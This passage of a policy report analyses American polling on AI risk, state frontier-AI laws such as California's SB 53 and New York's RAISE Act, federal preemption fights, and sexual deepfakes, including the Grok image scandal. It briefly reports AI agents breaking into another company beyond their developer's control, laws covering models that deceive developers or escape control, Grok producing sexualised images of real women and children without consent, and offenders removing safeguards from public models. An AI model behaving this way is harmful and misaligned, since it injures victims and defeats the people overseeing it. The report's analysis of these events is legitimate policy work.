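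- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned.
- Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers.

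These figures are well above the 45% that YouGov found in the spring, but they don't prove that concern rose over the summer, because the polls asked different questions. Agreeing that a system "could potentially threaten" survival is less extreme than agreeing that one would end the human race, and Politico's respondents could choose "moderate" as an answer.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The first answer covers catastrophes too, such as a terrorist making a virus with AI's help, so the result doesn't show that most Americans consider catastrophe far-fetched. But a campaign focused only on rogue AI would leave out what most people fear more, even two months after agents had broken into another company.

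### Transfer, warnings or the incident

Concern about extinction recovered from 37% to 45%, mostly between March and June 2025. The recovery came before the break-in and the September warnings, so neither can explain it. Some worries about present harms grew in the same three months. According to YouGov, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and worries about dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity rose by similar amounts.

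Concern about near-term harms may have carried over to catastrophic risk, but a common cause could produce the same pattern. News of more capable AI could have increased all of these worries at once, or the June sample could have included more people who distrust technology. Between August 2024 and June 2025, concern about extinction grew while fear about jobs, the harm that campaigners most often recommend leading with, declined. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31%.

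YouGov repeated its extinction question in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%. If much of the liberal increase came over the summer, it came while opinions of everyday AI were fairly steady:

| Pollster | Answer | Before | After |
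|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance. Quinnipiac's figure had already risen by 11 points in the year to March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), so Americans had turned against everyday AI before the break-in. If fear of extinction grew while opinions of everyday AI held steady, the warnings or the incident would explain it better than transfer would. But YouGov compared liberals and conservatives on only two dates, three years apart, so liberals might have become more worried well before July.

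The warnings probably reached more people than the break-in did, at least at first. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, while most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the break-in until a speech described it. About half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products, a suspicion critics had voiced in 2023. Quinnipiac nevertheless found that 74% had little or no trust in the same leaders.

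The break-in may also have made the warnings more believable, since a researcher who resigns over fears of losing control of AI is easier to take seriously when a leading company has just lost control of some. Pollsters cannot separate the two effects without a late-August survey that asked the same question about extinction. Reuters/Ipsos polled in August, but the question it repeated was about AI's effect on society.

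On balance, the timing gives little support to the idea that concern about near-term harms led to concern about catastrophic risk. This may still have happened for some people, since a national poll can't show whether those who grew angry about data centres or deepfakes also became afraid of extinction.

The evidence is stronger for the political claim, which doesn't depend on concern about near-term harms transferring to catastrophic risk. In March 2026, CBS News (2026) found that Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it, though this is only a correlation.

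### A growing divide over danger

In 2023, conservatives were three points more worried about extinction from AI than liberals. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives. This shift is a setback for people who hoped AI risk would stay out of party politics.

In October 2025, the Clearer Thinking survey found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, and its report called AI a non-partisan topic. A year later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Clearer Thinking survey was small and could have missed a modest gap, but probably not one this large.

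The parties had begun to move apart before Trump dismissed the warnings, so his dismissal does not fully explain the split, even though many voters take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares surveys from late 2024 and July 2026. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Neither change shows up in the national average, which barely moved.

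The divide also makes transfer less plausible. In the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% in four months, a slightly larger rise than among Democrats. If such opposition led people to fear extinction, conservatives should have become more worried too. The comparison is rough, because not all Republicans are conservative and the surveys cover different periods.

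### Agreement on safeguards

Republicans and Democrats still want many of the same rules. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and the parties differed by two to six points on its other main safety proposals. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation.

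Those surveys came before the September warnings, but the agreement seems to have lasted. At the end of September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% disagreed, which is too few to include most Republicans.

Democrats and Republicans agree less when a question involves a larger sacrifice or a judgement on the government. In the Politico poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump's. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans can say they want an off switch without criticising a Republican president, but it is harder for them to say the government has neglected AI without criticising him.

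Some of the agreed rules directly target catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about mandatory standards that would stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Voters preferred these standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, so the public wants much weaker restrictions than groups such as ControlAI do.

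The institute's data-centre questions suggest how a local grievance might lead to wider rules. Voters preferred a data centre with safeguards to a complete ban by 47% to 38%. The safeguards included protection against extreme risks, but also worker protections and transparency requirements, so some voters may have chosen the package for those reasons.

Many voters haven't decided who should make the rules for AI. When YouGov asked in spring 2026 whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% said yes, 40% said no and 30% were unsure. In an AI Policy Institute poll that offered several options, including letting states act until Congress did, only 16% chose to bar state regulation.

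### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether these opinions affected votes. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A month before the vote, the Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major races.

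All of these are present harms or fears about the near future. Two-thirds of Americans had just told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but candidates mostly talked about problems voters could see on their bills or their children's phones. The message tests supported that choice.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. One possible reason is that voters who were frightened of AI did not see either party as the better choice. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better at dealing with it.

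It may take a crisis for AI to decide a national election. In a discussion published by the online magazine The Argument, its director of political data compared AI with abortion. Before *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was overturned, polls showed that ending it was unpopular but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. On this view, 73% of Americans can worry about human survival and still vote on other issues until AI causes a crisis they cannot ignore.

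Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the midterms, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. This is weaker evidence of what voters wanted than it seems, because campaign groups choose whom to support, and a group that backed more Democrats would have done well regardless of its position on AI. The results may still matter to legislators, who now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Transformer therefore considers strong AI legislation much more likely. But the winning candidates mostly made promises about jobs, electricity and children, and any federal law on catastrophic risk would still need to be signed by a president who has dismissed the danger.

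## The fight over state AI laws in the United States

Congress has passed no law that makes AI companies guard against catastrophe, so the only American rules of this kind come from the states. The fights over these rules test the last step in the political claim, that people mobilised by present harms help to win or protect rules against catastrophe. Actors, unions and parents have tried to do this since 2024, with some success, but they could not keep the rules strong. Politicians trying to override state laws have since learned to exempt child safety.

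### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), developers would have had to share their safety plans with the attorney general and have a way to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

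Critics used the distraction argument against the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San José, wrote to Wiener that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that reliable tests for dangerous models did not exist yet, and that liability would stop companies from releasing models for others to build on. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business lobby, also complained that the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical".

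A lobby can complain about neglected harms without wanting rules on them. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, had already sued to block a California law on children's online safety. Lofgren's objection deserves more weight because she supported parts of SB 1047, including its whistleblower protections.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions even when no one was using the model in a high-risk setting. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30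 days.

Some of those bills gave actors more control over digital copies of themselves. These narrow protections did not end Hollywood's interest in AI. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures thanked Newsom for them and urged him to sign SB 1047 as well, on the grounds that it was "about protecting everyone". The leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, joined the appeal. The National Organization for Women also supported the bill, and after the veto its president, Christian Nunes, argued in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* that the harms of unregulated AI would fall disproportionately on vulnerable people.

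This is good evidence that people who organise around a present harm can later support rules to prevent catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that the present harm changed the actors' minds, since many of them were already politically active. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after they published their letter supporting it.

### Two lighter laws

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out its main requirements:

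- Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- They must summarise their risk assessments publicly when they release a new model, and send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally.
- All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
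- Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

SB 53 requires a company to say whether and how it tests for dangerous capabilities, but lets the company decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 apply to SB 53 too. The new law targets only the largest models and adds a revenue threshold, although the expert group he convened after the veto had warned against judging risk by the size of the developer. It covers none of the harms on Lofgren's list. Neglect of present harms therefore can't have made SB 1047 unacceptable to him. SB 53's lighter burden on companies better explains why he signed it, though by then the expert group had also given him the study of the evidence he wanted.

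New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It likewise requires large developers to publish safety protocols, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that the act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

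Both laws lost much of their force on the way:

| Provision | Earlier version | After negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: maximum fine per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| SB 53: independent audits | from 2030 | none |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | employees and contractors | employees |
| RAISE Act: maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act: maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

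California's legislators also narrowed the incidents that companies have to report. Under one clause of SB 53, companies must report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that clause would not have required a report. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it applied to the break-in.

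Leicht feared that a broad coalition would drop catastrophic risk from its bills, but that did not happen here. The Assembly committee says provisions were cut from SB 53 because of "opposition concerns", and the opponents were mostly business groups. Anthropic supported the bill, noting that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading companies already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

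### What parents asked for and what they supported

The 56 listed supporters of SB 53 include groups concerned with catastrophic risk and groups concerned with near-term harms. The Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative are on the list, along with three labour organisations and about ten groups for children, parents or young people, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

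Such groups had found a powerful cause in chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Garcia and Raine's father both testified to the US Senate that September.

These cases led most directly to rules about chatbots. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users. New York's legislature later passed a bill that Common Sense Media praised for protecting children from chatbots that could become "a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach".

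SB 53 would have done almost nothing for Garcia or the Raines. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve an AI model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred teenagers to kill themselves in separate conversations would not meet this definition. SB 53 would not protect an employee who exposed the problem unless the company had also broken its published framework or another of the law's rules.

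Parents nevertheless had a reason to support such laws. In a letter published by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), more than 150 of them asked Hochul in December 2025 to sign the RAISE Act without changes. They argued that social media companies had often known their products were harming children and had chosen to do nothing, and they wanted New York not to repeat the mistake with AI. This is a version of the evidential claim, because the parents could conclude from the companies' record that such companies should not police themselves, without needing a theory of superintelligence.

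A week later Hochul signed a weaker version of the act than the parents had asked for, with fines cut by 90%. The parents may have helped save it from a veto, since the privacy association IAPP notes that Hochul used nearly all the time available before signing.

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Both laws might have been unenforceable under a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republican leaders in Congress proposed in 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to pressure states to comply. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only the Republican Thom Tillis opposed.

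The margin overstates how many senators objected to the moratorium. Even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after his attempt at a compromise failed. Opponents' statements before the vote are better evidence of why the moratorium failed.

Opponents of the moratorium talked about children more than anything else. Parents whose children had died because of online harms appealed to senators to remove it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, warned that the moratorium would obstruct efforts to protect children and prevent sexual abuse imagery. Deepfakes came up mostly in connection with such imagery and with artists. The Take It Down Act had already addressed sexual deepfakes at the federal level.

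Artists mattered in this fight because of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Nashville's music industry had championed her state's ELVIS Act to stop AI from copying artists' voices without consent. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, Blackburn also stressed states' right to protect their residents, and noted that 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Reason magazine reported that Senator Rand Paul objected to it as federal overreach. California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) describes a May letter in which state legislators from both parties cited the risks to children and suggested that the moratorium might violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

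Catastrophic risk played a much smaller part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in the New York Times in June that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, but the senators who led the opposition mainly talked about children, consumers and artists.

Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium on state AI laws to five years and to exempt certain laws. PBS reports that the changes included language to protect child safety and the ELVIS Act. They did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later because of "problems with the language", and Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not. Cantwell argued that it would not have protected children. Had Cruz offered a more convincing exemption, the moratorium might well have passed, and California would have had to choose between enforcing SB 53, which addresses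 catastrophic risk, and keeping its broadband money.

The vote is therefore the best example of the political claim holding without any transfer of concern. Angry parents and musicians accidentally protected two bills on catastrophic risk that had not yet become law. Blackburn wrote that states should keep their powers until Congress passed laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people and data privacy. Congress could have met those conditions without doing anything about catastrophic risk. Objections based on states' rights are harder to satisfy this way, because they apply to every kind of state law.

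### Exempting child safety

In November 2025, Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt failed too, and in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law preempting them. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety and most rules on data centres, two of the causes that had mobilised the most people, but the order made no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

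The next major proposal offered federal rules in return for preempting those laws. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Federal rules would have replaced the frontier laws of California and New York and a similar one from Illinois. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

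Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, was one of the objectors. It warned that the draft would stop states from passing even light rules on transparency and testing. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill, and Trahan's office announced the endorsement in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

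The FRONTIER Act would give people worried about catastrophe more than the states have. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53, and to report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. These people might still worry about a consumer group dropping its opposition once the rules it cares about most are safe, but Public Knowledge also argued for binding rules on frontier models during development, before release and afterwards.

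AI safety groups also mostly welcomed the bill. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, calling the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Leicht calling it "a good bill". Trahan's office chose favourable comments, but several include criticism. Since 2025, catastrophic risk had gained its own defenders in the negotiations. Recent events helped them, and one supporter cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to act.

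Child safety also seems to have delayed work on catastrophic risk at least once. In September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge the decision in court. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. If that was the real reason, this is a rare documented case of a present harm taking legislative time from catastrophic risk, but the delay seems to have lasted only weeks.

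The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. If the override covers child-safety laws, it will probably revive the 2025 coalition. If it covers only catastrophic risk, parents will have much less reason to fight it, even if the federal rules are weak.

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, had asked for the bill to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Without that change, companies could stop sending incident reports to California before the federal government was ready to receive them.

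## Sexual deepfakes

Child safety did more than any other cause to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws in 2025, and sexual deepfakes are one way AI already harms children. They also harm many adults, most of them women.

Faking a sexual image of someone used to take skill. A forger had to find a body that matched the victim's, cut out the face, and adjust the skin tone and lighting by hand. The first deepfakes, in 2017, automated the face swap, but the maker still had to train a model on many pictures of the victim. Modern image generators have already learned what people, clothes and rooms look like from huge collections of captioned pictures, so a user can describe a picture in words, or upload a photograph and ask for a change. With "nudification" apps, the user only has to upload a photograph and press a button.

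The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports the same change in this imagery, where single applications now do what once required several tools and some expertise. But the most realistic material still takes skill. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, many of the images its analysts see come from complex methods that take months to master.

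In the formula for how a harm grows, cheap, simple apps mainly increase the number of attempts to make a fake. More capable models make more of those attempts convincing, and they can increase the damage from each success by producing video as well as still pictures.

### What the IWF has counted

The IWF has counted AI-made abuse images for longer than most organisations. Its analysts check whether each image breaks British law, which treats a fake that is indistinguishable from a photograph as a photograph. They first saw such images in spring 2023. The table draws on IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

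| Period | Still images | Videos | Reports containing AI-made material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
| January–June 2026 | 6,310 | no figure | no figure |

The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from the IWF's reported increase. The IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025 and called this a 14% increase, so the 2024 total was about 7,000, nearly all of them still images. This means still images fell by about a third in 2025, while reports more than doubled and videos rose more than 260-fold. The IWF's data could support a headline about a fall, a modest rise or a very large rise, depending on the unit.

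In early 2026, the IWF found about 40% more AI-made images in six months than in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore nearly tripled, but 2025 was a low year, and compared with 2024 the rate rose by about 80%. That is still fast growth, but from a small base, as AI-made images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025.

These counts depend on where analysts look, what people report, and whether analysts can recognise a fake. The IWF reports that AI images used to look glossy and airbrushed, but that in 2025 many were as grainy and badly lit as real photographs. Its analysts often identify them only because they already know the victim from earlier material. As the fakes improve, more of them may be counted as real photographs, so their number could be growing faster than measured.

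### What victims report

Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets British children report sexual images of themselves, so the number of reports doesn't depend on how hard analysts search. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports contained illegal material.

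The rate doubled, which supports the IWF's other evidence of growth. But the service only added the option to mark an image as fake in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children learning about it. The category also includes images edited without AI.

Most victims never contact a helpline, but surveys can reach some of them. In a 2024 study by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said they had been victims of fake sexual images. The true share could be higher, because people often don't know that such an image of them exists. In the United States, 15% of high-school students told the Center for Democracy & Technology that they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the 2023–24 school year. Hundreds of students may know about a single image, so this is not the share who were victims. Both surveys predate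 the Grok scandal.

### The eight million deepfakes

Officials and journalists often quote much larger numbers. In 2025 the British government projected that people would share eight million deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure was an estimate from DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake-detection software, and Reuters reported it in May of that year. It covered video and voice deepfakes of every kind on social media, including political ones and jokes.

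Eight million is exactly 16 times 500,000, or four doublings in two years. The larger figure looks like an extrapolation from an assumed growth rate, and a company that sells detection software has an interest in a large number. Neither figure is evidence of how many people have been depicted in sexual deepfakes.

### The Grok scandal

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has an account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began to flood that account with requests to alter photographs of real women and children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that users asked Grok to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, which added to the humiliation but also let researchers count the images.

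The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. Conger and colleagues separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that a third analysis, by the research group AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images.

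The sample is so large that chance could shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way, but classification mistakes could shift it much more. The total also doesn't show how many images depicted real people without their consent, or how many were illegal, since "sexualised" is a broader category.

The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) presents this estimate as a minimum, writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 child abuse images. The estimate is also not comparable with the IWF's count, because IWF analysts check each image against the law. Still, even if only a tenth of the 23,000 were illegal, Grok would have produced about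 half as many illegal images in 11 days as the IWF found in all of 2025.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), while Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. X restricted the feature further on 14 January. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal.

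The problem continued after the restrictions. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images after X changed its own service, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

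Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block a site. After X fixed a fault that let accounts without age checks see pornography, Ofcom narrowed the case to whether X had broken the law on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no findings on that question.

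Britain's Online Safety Act covers what people share on a platform, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act did not let Ofcom investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X, which was still pending in early December.

### Laws against publishers and toolmakers

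The American Take It Down Act mainly targets people who publish sexual images without consent and platforms that host them. Knowingly publishing such an image, whether real or synthetic, has been a crime since 19 May 2025. Platforms have had to offer victims a way to request removal since 19 May 2026 (IAPP, *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*). The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform rules, which require removal of the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC (2026)).

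*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a man received 15 years under the act's criminal provisions in September 2026. His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so the case is a poor guide to the sentence for a single deepfake.

Enforcement against companies has been milder. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but does not seem to have announced any by early December. In the letters, the FTC objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. A company could apparently resolve that objection by adding a request form and still sell the tool.

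Minnesota went further by banning nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both nudification apps and Grok but argues that the law is so broad that it violates free speech. If the court agrees, American legislators will find it harder to regulate image generators than to punish the people who misuse them.

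Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse images, and the IWF lists a ban on nudification tools among the government's other measures. The government also plans to let approved bodies test whether models can produce child abuse images, but the IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release. In a poll of 2,204 British adults that the IWF published in March 2026, 78% agreed that companies should have to do this. Such a duty could also cover dangerous biology.

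The European Union has the strictest rule. On 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Companies that sell general image generators must build in adequate safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban therefore applies to the makers of the technology, as ControlAI's proposal would have.

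NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day later. The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their platforms, and its guidelines on the ban were still in draft. One day is too soon to judge a law, but anonymous sites outside Europe will be harder to fine than xAI.

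Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and thinks it might have done better to vigorously enforce its existing rules on platforms. That is a fair criticism of the case against X, but rules on platforms don't apply to someone who makes a fake with a separate app and sends it privately to a victim.

### Release decisions

xAI ignored a publicly known danger. The IWF had published its first research on AI-made abuse images in October 2023, more than two years before the scandal. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. Internal documents reportedly show that the team in charge of preventing serious harm had only two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had tens of millions of users.

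This supports the evidential claim, because a leading developer released a system with a well-known danger and corrected it only after a public outcry. The evidence concerns only one company, and other large chatbots did not cause a scandal on this scale. But one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the worst company's conduct may matter more than the average company's.

The case is a weaker guide to how xAI would handle a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Sexual images attract users, so a company has a commercial reason to leave safeguards weak, but hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot because it explains nerve agents. The case is a better guide to dangerous features that customers want, such as AI agents that work for days without supervision, because a company also loses business by being careful with those.

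X's risk reports may be the most relevant evidence for laws on catastrophic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of all three of its annual reports, and that one report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also rely heavily on developers to assess their own risks. A company that can overlook a chatbot millions of people use in public could also overlook a dangerous ability that only its researchers have seen. Independent audits would guard against this better than another company report.

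### Safeguards on public models

X could restrict Grok because Grok runs on computers that its owner controls. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces. Anyone can then run a private copy, remove its filters or train it further on new pictures. The IWF reports that offenders often use images of real abuse victims for this training, and its analysts have seen offenders celebrate "uncensored" models in dark-web forums.

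The IWF's observations show that some determined users get past safeguards, though it did not measure how often safeguards fail. A later law cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the original training, but users who have that material can train the model on it themselves.

The same weakness would apply to a public model that could help design a virus. The consequences might be less immediate than with deepfakes, because making a virus requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Governments can restrict some of those things even after the weights are public. They have fewer such options against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which, like deepfakes, require little more than a computer.

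### How fast the law responded

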